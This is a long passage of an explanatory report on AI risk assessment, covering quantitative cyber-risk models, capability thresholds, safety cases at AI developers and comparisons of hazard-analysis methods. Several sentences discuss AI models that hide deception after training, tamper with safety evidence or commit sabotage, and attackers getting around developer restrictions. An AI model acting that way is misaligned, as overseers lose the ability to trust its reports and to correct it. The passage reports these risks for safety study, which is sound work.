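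A reader can find each of these choices and replace it with a better one, which is an advantage over the word "likely". But the final figure can also change for reasons that have little to do with crime. With the best AI of 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven scenarios and fell below it in two, including ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers offer two explanations for the decreases. The estimators thought that AI tools of the time might mislead or slow down attackers, and they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

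The second explanation matters because of how the method calculates an average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. With values of 1, 10 and 40, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10 and the estimated risk falls by about a quarter.

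Simulated experts made the estimates in those two scenarios. Nine human specialists estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and the increase in total risk they predicted was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. A government that used the simulated figures could therefore set its cyber defence budget far too low.

SaferAI also expects the method to underestimate the risk of rare, extreme attacks. Experts give a range for the average damage, and that range can easily leave out an attack that costs a thousand times more than usual, so SaferAI recommends modelling these risks separately. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because each had to be narrow enough for experts to estimate. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think they may help to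 rank risks. Even the ranking needs caution, because a narrower range can lower one scenario's estimate without changing another's.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

SaferAI acknowledges that its choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. Wisakanto and colleagues put more work into finding hazards that have no precedent. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a technique that became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme. For a nuclear plant, analysts use it to estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage the reactor core, then look for points where a safeguard would interrupt the sequence.

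The technique needs changes to work for AI. Analysts of a power grid can combine the known failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. A neural network has no such list of parts, and it may meet its objectives in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore estimate the likelihood of whole pathways from the AI system to a harm, rather than a failure rate for each part.

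Assessors begin with a taxonomy, an organised list of aspects of the system, including its capabilities, the subjects it knows about, and its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). For each aspect, they ask what harm could follow. They then trace pathways forwards from the system to society and backwards from a harm to its possible causes. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook collects the results in a report card.

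SaferAI's summary of the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* includes a formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

In the calendar agent example, a user's violent former partner still receives invitations. An assessor who reaches `send_email` under "affordances" should ask who gets the emails, and might then find this hazard without help from a domestic violence adviser. The agent can certainly send emails, so the probability that the capability exists is 1. If, in a given year, one user in 1,000 has a former partner who uses the emails to follow the user's movements, and one such case in 25 ends in violence, then the yearly risk of violence per user is 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/25, or one in 25,000.

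These inputs are invented, and a real assessor might not have much better ones, which is the argument for using bands. One in 25,000 falls in the band between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and would stay there if the true rate of misuse were twice as high. The developer can still learn from a rough answer. At one in 25,000, an agent with 100,000 users would contribute to about four violent incidents a year.

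The bands also bring back the earlier ranking error. Wisakanto and colleagues combine likelihood and severity in a matrix with ten levels, and if each band covers a factor of ten, the $9 million and $1.1 million risks still come out in the wrong order. Ten levels do at least separate a serious loss from a global catastrophe, which three levels may not. If assessors also record the estimate behind each band, others can check the ranking.

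Much still depends on judgement, including the choice of pathways to follow. SaferAI warns that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The formula also applies only when somebody misuses the system, so it doesn't fit the original leak to Bob, where nobody meant any harm.

### Why critics distrust the numbers

Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, so in her view more precise failure probabilities do not solve the main problem. In her account of the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the plant had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance and flawed design had weakened them. Some, such as refrigeration, were out of use because of economic pressure.

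Suppose a plant has four safeguards, each with a one in ten chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is one in 10,000. But if a manager who is short of money stops paying to maintain all four, the true chance could be closer to one in ten, far higher than calculated.

She also objects to the timing of risk calculations. Many projects assess safety after finishing most of the design, when nobody wants to find a serious problem. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the accident report found that the safety work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for unsafe features. An AI developer close to a release date would be under the same pressure, and could easily produce a low probability if half the inputs were guesses.

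People who favour numbers can accept much of this. Wisakanto and colleagues agree that component failure rates don't suit AI. SaferAI's method can represent a shortage of money as a shared cause that makes all four safeguards more likely to fail, but only if someone thinks to include it. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. Leveson's constraints could supply the guarantees. For the calendar agent, ordinary code that withholds the titles of private events comes close to a guarantee, unlike an instruction telling the model to be discreet.

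Invented numbers can also look more precise than they are, and small errors grow when analysts multiply estimates together. If an attack has five stages and each has a 63% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 10% of the time. If experts instead put each stage at 73%, an estimate that looks reasonable by itself, they calculate a 21% chance, about double the true figure.

Adversaries are also hard to model because, unlike mechanical parts, they try something else when an attack stops working. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that was known for both locking and stealing files but now increasingly only steals them. A model that counts only attacks that do both would show the risk falling while the group kept extorting its victims. SaferAI accepts that analysts will have to keep revising and replacing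 such models.

SaferAI's risk model also leaves out how defenders might respond, because the researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. It assumes that attackers can use all of the AI model's abilities, since determined people can usually get around a developer's restrictions. This makes the results less useful for choosing safeguards, because the calculation doesn't include the developer's own. The researchers suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which would let a developer estimate the effect of better restrictions.

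People who favor numbers mainly answer these objections by arguing that a verbal rating hides the same guesses. One assessor may use "unlikely" for a 1% chance and another for a 20% chance, and both can sign the same report without noticing that they disagree by a factor of 20. If they write down 1% and 20%, they can see the disagreement and discuss it. This argument is persuasive when the assessors are debating among themselves, but less so when they pass the figure to a manager who never sees the discussion, because "unlikely" sounds more like an opinion than a percentage does.

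SaferAI ran a small test of whether reviewers catch bad numbers. Its researchers changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave the scenario to a cybersecurity specialist. He objected to all three. They had raised one best guess from 50% to 85%, and he suggested about 60%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one specialist, and the researchers had warned him that some values might be false. They also didn't test whether he would have caught the same changes if the estimates had been written in words instead of numbers.

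### Whether numbers would change the safeguard

Both sides want the developer to choose better safeguards, so it matters whether numbers would change the choice. Suppose the calendar agent moves 4,000 work meetings a year because of medical appointments. The panel's three estimates of how often its email would reveal the reason were 1%, 5% and 40%. The developer is considering two safeguards. Asking users to approve each email might stop only 80% of the leaks, because busy people approve some messages without reading them. Withholding the titles of events marked as private might stop 90%, with the rest coming from private events that aren't marked.

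| Chance of a leak per email | Leaks with no safeguard | Leaks with user approval | Leaks with titles withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| 5% | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| 40% | 1,600 | 320 | 160 |

Withholding titles is the better safeguard in every row, so the experts' disagreement about the risk, by a factor of 40, doesn't affect the choice between these safeguards. The STPA analysis led to the same choice without using probabilities.

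The size of the risk does affect how much effort safeguards are worth. If the developer withholds titles and also asks for approval, and approval still stops 80% of the remaining leaks, then adding approval prevents about three leaks a year at the lowest estimate and 128 at the highest. Users would have to read 4,000 emails in either case. Preventing three leaks may not justify that much work, but preventing 128 probably would.

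A different number could reverse the choice between the safeguards. If people mark only 70% of their medical appointments as private, withholding titles stops fewer leaks than asking for approval. The developer can measure that percentage in a trial with a few dozen users, without a panel or a simulation. For a product like this, measuring how well the safeguards work is probably more useful than refining an estimate of the original risk.

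Developers can't run such a trial for an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, so the case for estimating the whole pathway numerically is stronger there. A developer has to divide a limited budget between dangers that nobody can observe safely, and a rough estimate may show that one is a thousand times larger than another. Opponents argue that a careful hazard analysis would lead to the same safeguards at less cost and with less false confidence.

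An experiment could test this by giving several teams the same AI system and budget. Half would choose safeguards using a hazard analysis with verbal ratings, and the other half would also estimate probabilities and losses. Testers would then run the system with each team's safeguards and count the harms. If both groups chose much the same safeguards, the estimates wouldn't have been worth the effort, which for SaferAI's method can be up to a month of part-time work by scarce experts for a single scenario. If the teams with numbers chose differently and their systems did less harm, that would be evidence against the critics.

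Researchers can't count catastrophes in this way, but they can check some of the estimates for the steps that lead up to them. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before experiments that compare what people can do with and without AI. One of its models also predicts that ransomware groups will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the increase should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. AI and crime are both changing quickly, so even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to one level of AI ability. A successful prediction would make the estimates more credible, but only the comparison between teams could show whether they help people choose better safeguards.

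## Capability thresholds and safety cases at AI developers

The companies that train the most capable models can't wait for such a comparison before deciding what to release. Their main tool is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) use thresholds in different ways.

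Capability thresholds are meant to address the open-ended uses of a general-purpose model. The maker of a calendar agent can review its three tools in an afternoon, but the company that trained the underlying model can't do this for every product that will use it. The company can test whether the model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. If the model can't, products that rely on it probably can't either, so one result covers thousands of uses. The main exception is an ability that the tests missed and that better tools or prompts later bring out.

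Setting thresholds in advance also gives engineers time to build the safeguards. If the company has already published a promise to use a safeguard, managers will find it harder to decide in the week of a launch that it is unnecessary.

Capability thresholds cover only very large harms. OpenAI limits its framework to harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and handles lesser harms elsewhere. A model could therefore pass all of these tests and still cause a smaller harm, such as telling Bob about the clinic.

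### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI tracks a capability that it can measure and that could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be one that people couldn't cause in the same way with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of capability meet these conditions, and each has two thresholds.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
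| Biology and chemistry | Gives a beginner meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
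| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

At the High capability threshold, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold, it must also have adequate safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

The process begins with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Staff test a version that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker would try to get around refusals. They still treat the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs slower tests by experts.

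If a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the plausible ways the associated harm could happen, match each one to safeguards, describe how well those safeguards work and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, further tests or stronger safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

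The list of ways the harm could happen is a small hazard analysis. Staff make the list when a model crosses a capability threshold, but the company's procedure for choosing safeguards doesn't specify a method for making it.

OpenAI applied these rules to a model called Astra in 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, based on a few days of internal results and on expert assessments. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model at that level.

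The first announcement was cautious, since OpenAI acted on doubt before it had proof. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewriting was under way in mid-August, when Astra was already close to that threshold. A threshold is a weaker promise if the company is still deciding what it requires when a model reaches it.

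### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's policy used to attach a fixed level of safeguards to each threshold. The company rewrote it in February 2026, and version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, calls for an argument instead. For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic explains that it can't yet say in detail which tests and safeguards will be needed.

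Anthropic's other thresholds cover new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and the automation of research. The research threshold, which is the most exactly defined, is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also count it as crossed if AI made two years of progress in one, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is a factor of 3 × 3, or 9, and two years of progress in one would be a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

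Even exact definitions take judgement to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. But it repeated a warning from the model's system card, the safety document published with a release, that ruling out such a crossing was becoming hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that the decision didn't rest on those assessments alone.

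Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both must approve the report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

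An outside review of the report is required if the trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model past the research threshold and leaves important information out of its public version. Outsiders also check each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement, in which internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. At all three companies, the organisation that wants to release the model makes the final decision.

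### Ability and risk

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, but risk also depends on who uses the model and what they connect it to. A model that can only chat with a student poses a different risk from the same model with access to a power company's control software.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that the safety practices emerging at frontier developers often do not align with established risk management and may even undermine it. Capability thresholds start from the model rather than from the system's purpose, users and surroundings, as an established risk assessment does.

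Developers take some account of context. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. OpenAI reassesses an existing model after a significant change in how it is released, such as letting customers train it further. But both companies do this to prevent catastrophes, so neither rule would lead anyone to ask what another company's calendar agent puts in its emails.

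### Safety cases

The strong argument that Anthropic asks for resembles what engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case consists of a claim about what is safe and under which conditions, evidence such as test results and design documents, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

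Suppose the calendar agent's maker claims that the agent won't tell colleagues about medical appointments. The argument is that every email passes through a filter that removes medical details. The evidence is a test in which the filter caught 998 of 1,000 revealing emails. A reviewer might well accept this and miss that the agent can also mention the appointment in the work meeting's description, where Bob can read it. That text never passes through the filter, so the claim is false even though the test result is accurate.

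The maker would have found the gap by searching `update_event` for hazards. A safety case can show that a company has dealt with the hazards it knows about, so the company first needs a good hazard analysis to find them. Without that analysis, a team may do what the Nimrod's assessors did and collect reasons to believe the system is safe.

OpenAI lists claims that a developer might make about a dangerous model. To address misuse, the developer could claim that the model reliably refuses to help malicious users, that monitors will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address harm that the model might cause on its own, the developer could claim that the model lacks the ability, that it follows human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the necessary permissions.

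Lack of ability is the easiest of these to support. Until 2025 OpenAI relied on its models' limitations in the areas it tracked, and Anthropic expects the first arguments that the risk of sabotage is low to rely on limited ability too. As models improve, developers will need evidence that their safeguards work or that the model has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic warns that AI systems may by then do much of the research behind the risk assessment, so reviewers would have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence.

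OpenAI went further after security incidents involving its own agents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI described as an "aspirational north star" because the complexity of new abilities makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines cover only this type of training and not the later use of the model.

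OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group was responsible for judging whether the safeguards for a release were sufficient.

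*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The argument covers companies that develop frontier models but not companies that build products on them. The calendar agent's maker would therefore not need a safety case, although it knows far more than the model's developer about who receives the emails.

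### What the developers were advised to do

Koessler and Schuett had given AI companies a wider choice of methods in 2023. They graded their ten techniques as follows:

| Grade | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Risk taxonomies, the Delphi technique, risk matrices |
| Recommended | Scenario analysis, the fishbone method, causal mapping, bow-tie analysis |
| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis, STPA, checklists |

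In the fishbone method, a team starts with a risk and repeatedly asks why it might occur. Causal mapping shows how several causes and consequences affect each other, and in cross-impact analysis, experts describe how the events that contribute to a risk are related. Koessler and Schuett excluded techniques originally developed for hardware reliability, which is probably why FMEA isn't on their list. They thought fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own for catastrophes with political and economic causes.

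Developers have followed part of this advice. Their lists of dangerous abilities are small taxonomies, and they consult experts and test their models. But the two companies' policies don't require a Delphi study, a bow-tie diagram or STPA. Koessler and Schuett advised against relying on a single technique.

They also wanted companies to ensure that the results affect decisions. Thresholds do this well because a company must act when it finds that a model has crossed one, whereas it can leave a finding in a risk register unaddressed for years. Developers have been slower to assess risks early. Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 94% thought that AI companies should assess risks before training a model. OpenAI's call for documentation before training runs continue came three years later, and it concerns runs that may begin with an already capable model.

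### How much risk is acceptable

Neither policy sets a numerical limit on risk. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's test is whether people become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. American aviation and Britain's nuclear industry do set numerical limits, such as aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure. Engineers have to admit when a design misses a limit like that, but it is much harder to show that safeguards fail to minimize risk "sufficiently."

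*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, makes this criticism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it as the author's own opinion. The essay estimates that well-run refineries accept at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but the astronauts know the danger and choose to go.

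The essay also cites Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb and decided he would leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The lower figure is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit. The author knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

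The comparison is rough because the survey covers a whole field, while the refinery figure covers one hazard in one year. Refineries also have decades of records, while AI companies have benchmarks. Even so, a company that calls its remaining risk acceptable must have some idea of how large that risk is.

Anthropic has moved towards meeting this demand. Its Risk Reports must discuss the absolute risk that remains from each threat, and Anthropic describes them as quantifying risk. But the policy doesn't require a probability, so a report could still give its conclusion in words.

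The essay's other worry is that training a model to pass a test for deception may just make it better at hiding deception. That failure would be hard to notice, like a flat spare tyre that may go undetected until someone needs it, and a safety case based on the test would be misleading.

Developers reply that the danger to the public depends on what all of them do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore doesn't promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if other developers don't. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change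 and stay more protective than the rival.

This argument is reasonable for one company, but every company can make it by pointing to the others. An airline couldn't defend an unsafe aircraft by showing that a competitor's was worse. Anthropic limits its use of this reasoning by promising that, if it clearly leads with a model past the research threshold, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.

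OpenAI has proposed common standards that would require every developer to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model crossed a set threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. OpenAI did not specify how the standards would be enforced. It suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also less informative about any particular harm than a biology test, so a developer would need even more hazard analysis to work out which safeguards each threshold requires.

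### What the rules require

Governments have begun to require some of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It documents how OpenAI assesses, manages and reduces the catastrophic risks covered by the California law, and summarises how the company does the same for the "systemic" risks covered by the EU code.

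The document has a wider scope than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. It includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria. Legal requirements therefore seem to have led the company to restore a hazard it had removed, although it calls its work on manipulation exploratory.

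The EU's code calls for risk modelling, which could be a fault tree, STPA or a numerical simulation. OpenAI reports that it models systemic risks and estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It identifies the risks through "a variety of structured processes", which it doesn't name.

ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for managing AI risk, has much the same stages as ISO 31000. Ziosi and colleagues note that it mainly addresses narrow AI systems, so it may suit the calendar agent better than the model inside it. IEC 31010, a general standard, names risk assessment techniques and helps assessors choose between them. Koessler and Schuett used it as the starting point for their ten techniques. OpenAI's account of its compliance suggests that a developer can meet its legal duties without telling the public which of these techniques it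 uses, if any.

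## Do these methods find the hazards that matter?

A regulator that wanted to require a particular technique would need evidence that it finds hazards the others miss. Such evidence is hard to get because even a list of 200 real hazards can omit one that later hurts someone, and nobody can tell from the list what is missing.

### What a fair test needs

To find out whether HAZOP or STPA works better on its calendar agent, a company needs separate teams, each trained in its own method and given the same documents and hours. Otherwise, the team that finds more hazards may have had more practice or time.

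The company also needs something to check the lists against, such as a later accident or a flaw that it knows about and the teams don't. If it only counts entries, a team can score highest by listing many trivial hazards, such as spelling mistakes in an email.

A comparison of these methods should also have several teams use each one. With only one team per method, a difference between the hazard lists may come from the people rather than the method. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work to warn that two risk analysts who start with the same information are very likely to get different results.

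### A fertiliser plant that caught fire

Leveson describes a trial by Jamal and colleagues (2022) as the most scientific and useful comparison of STPA with HAZOP so far. It covered the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, a multidisciplinary HAZOP team, led by people with decades of experience, studied the design and recommended 436 actions. Other people reviewed the team's results.

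The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The plant should have cut off the supply of seal gas, which keeps other gases from leaking out of machinery, whenever a reactor called the methanator shut down. The HAZOP team hadn't identified this requirement.

Jamal and colleagues then had an STPA team analyse the same system. The team reportedly knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant began operating. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Both teams found ordinary faults such as a blocked valve, but according to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant needed.

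Leveson's theory would predict this. Teams use HAZOP to look for departures from the intended design, and here the intended design itself lacked something. A team may consider what happens if the valve closes late without ever checking whether the design requires it to close.

However, the choice of plant favoured STPA. HAZOP had already missed a hazard there, so STPA could only do as well or better. Some of the 436 actions may have prevented other accidents, but nobody can count those. To balance the trial, researchers would also need to have a HAZOP team look for the cause of an accident at a plant that had relied on STPA.

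Leveson doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made. If it made 2,000, finding the right one would be less impressive. The team could also ask questions about the plant, and anyone who knew about the fire could have unintentionally given hints when answering. The account covers only one plant and comes from the inventor of STPA.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Sulaman and colleagues noticed that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods like FMEA came from people who had helped develop STPA. In one of them, STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official analyses of an air traffic procedure. Sulaman and colleagues wanted an independent test, so they compared STPA with FMEA on a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

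One researcher analysed the system with STPA. A colleague with 20 years of industrial experience then applied FMEA, using the same documents but without reading the STPA results. The two analyses took about the same time, although nobody measured it precisely. The first researcher found 22 hazards with STPA, and the colleague found 21 with FMEA.

The paper reports that the methods shared 13 hazards, with nine found only by STPA and eight only by FMEA. Its detailed list shows a slightly different result. Two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries, so the 13 shared FMEA entries match only 11 STPA hazards. Counting each of those matches once gives:

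| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |
| Total | 30 |

A carmaker that used only STPA would have missed eight of these hazards, and one that used only FMEA would have missed 11.

Some of the missed hazards look serious. Only STPA found that false signals could make the car brake for no reason, which could cause a rear-end crash. Only FMEA found that the system might fail to switch to manual braking, a failure that tied for the highest risk score in the FMEA worksheet. FMEA also found that an attacker could impersonate a measuring device.

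The results only partly support the claim that FMEA can't find software problems. Five of the eight hazards that only FMEA found involved software, compared with eight of the 11 that only STPA found. STPA did better on interactions between components, which accounted for two of its unique hazards and none of FMEA's. It also gave more detailed causes, such as a signal that arrives late or not at all.

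The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking the fish they catch, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. FMEA found 19 hazards, and STPA had found 11 of them, or 58%. If STPA found 58% of all the hazards, then its 22 hazards imply a total of about 38, which is about eight more than the 30 that the two methods found together.

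That estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. In practice, both analysts will notice the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Eight is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though the counts are too small to give a precise estimate.

We can't tell from the study how much of the difference came from the methods, because a different person used each method. Two FMEA specialists might also have agreed on only 11 of 30 hazards. There was no later accident to show which hazards mattered most, and the system involved drivers so little that neither analyst found any human errors.

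*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with HAZOP on driverless vehicles that move containers around a port. The vehicles share roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. Both teams had the same description of the system and about the same amount of time. They exchanged some ideas at the start, when they agreed on what to analyse.

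HAZOP and STPA produced mostly similar scenarios. Many of the dangers involved commands that came late or in the wrong order, and both methods prompt the team to consider those. The researchers still thought that STPA was better suited to finding cases where the vehicles work as designed and cause harm anyway, and that a HAZOP team might forget to check whether a vehicle had carried out a command. But a HAZOP team can add its own guide words for the hazards of driverless vehicles, though this team didn't come up with any.

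Heikkilä and colleagues based these conclusions on the participants' experience and didn't publish counts of shared and unique findings, so their comparison is weaker evidence than the one on the car. Teikari, who reviewed hazard analysis methods for nuclear control systems in 2014, reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that the older methods had missed. This fits both comparisons, but it doesn't show how many faults the older methods would have found that STPA missed.

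In reply to studies that find little difference, Leveson says that published comparisons often compare HAZOP experts with people new to STPA, and often use very simple systems. Her criticism partly applies to the port study, where the STPA team's lead analyst had used the method before but all the researchers had more experience with traditional methods. Sulaman and colleagues also deliberately chose a simple system to avoid misunderstandings. But most AI companies that try STPA will be new to it, so a trial with beginners may predict their results better than one with experts.

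### What AI practitioners have shown

There is less evidence from AI systems. Rismani and colleagues found only a few earlier examples of STPA applied to AI, and they revised the wording of their own guideline after a pilot study. They chose their three cases partly because they could work closely with the people building the systems. An outside assessor may not have that access, and would then have to work out the control structure from published documents.

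Neither their study nor *Beyond the ML Model*, which used FMEA, checked its results against a flaw that the analysts didn't know about. A company can learn from these studies that the methods are usable, but not which one to choose.

Google's STPA pilot, which Mylius describes, comes closer to a proper test because its engineers could compare their findings with real incidents. An earlier analysis would probably have prevented some of those incidents, but it is much easier to see how an analysis would have caught a problem once the problem is known. The pilot also had no second team using FMEA or HAZOP, which might have found the same defects.

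None of these studies measured whether separate analysts reach the same results on an AI system. Their results may well differ. For the calendar agent, one analyst could list an honest explanation to Bob as a hazard, while another could list a refusal to explain.

### Language models as analysts

Language models could make hazard analysis much less work, and several groups have built tools that use them to draft STPA tables. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, point out that these tools can make dangerous mistakes. A tool may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or doesn't apply, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". It may also keep no record of which model and instructions produced a result, so nobody can check the work later.

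Tetteh and colleagues built a tool to reduce these problems. A language model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of a controller, a command and one of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that combination doesn't apply. Automatic checks look for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. The tool won't email the report or produce a PDF until the errors are gone or an engineer gives a reason to override them.

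For the calendar agent, the software would create four slots for `send_email` and four for `update_event`, so the model would have to consider an email sent too early. This improves on asking a chatbot for a list of hazards, but the software can only create slots for controllers and commands that the model has listed. If the model overlooks the company system that forwards Bob's email to a shared inbox, the software won't create any slots for it.

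The researchers then applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools as a class, which they call a meta-STPA. The controllers included the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call. The hazards included a model call that nobody logs and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. From these they derived eight rules for running such tools, to go with 21 rules for the analysis itself.

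To test this, they ran the tool on its own design and checked how many of the 29 rules came up in its analysis. Two advanced models together covered 18 of the 21 rules for the analysis and all eight rules for running the tool. A weaker pair covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

These scores are a limited measure of coverage because a rule counted as covered if certain words appeared in the text. An analysis could mention logging without explaining why it mattered. A language model that judged the results agreed only modestly with the word search, with a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tool's instructions also contained the eight rules, but in a separate test it raised more of these issues without any rules than with them, so the issues probably come up whenever a model analyses an AI tool.

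To their credit, Tetteh and colleagues reported that last result, and also that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. They also found that the 21 rules raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference.

Better behaviour is useful because an engineer can't rely on a tool that invents standards, but it doesn't show that the tool finds hazards. These tests didn't measure whether the tool could find a flaw that had caused a real accident, or whether it found more hazards than a human team with the same documents.

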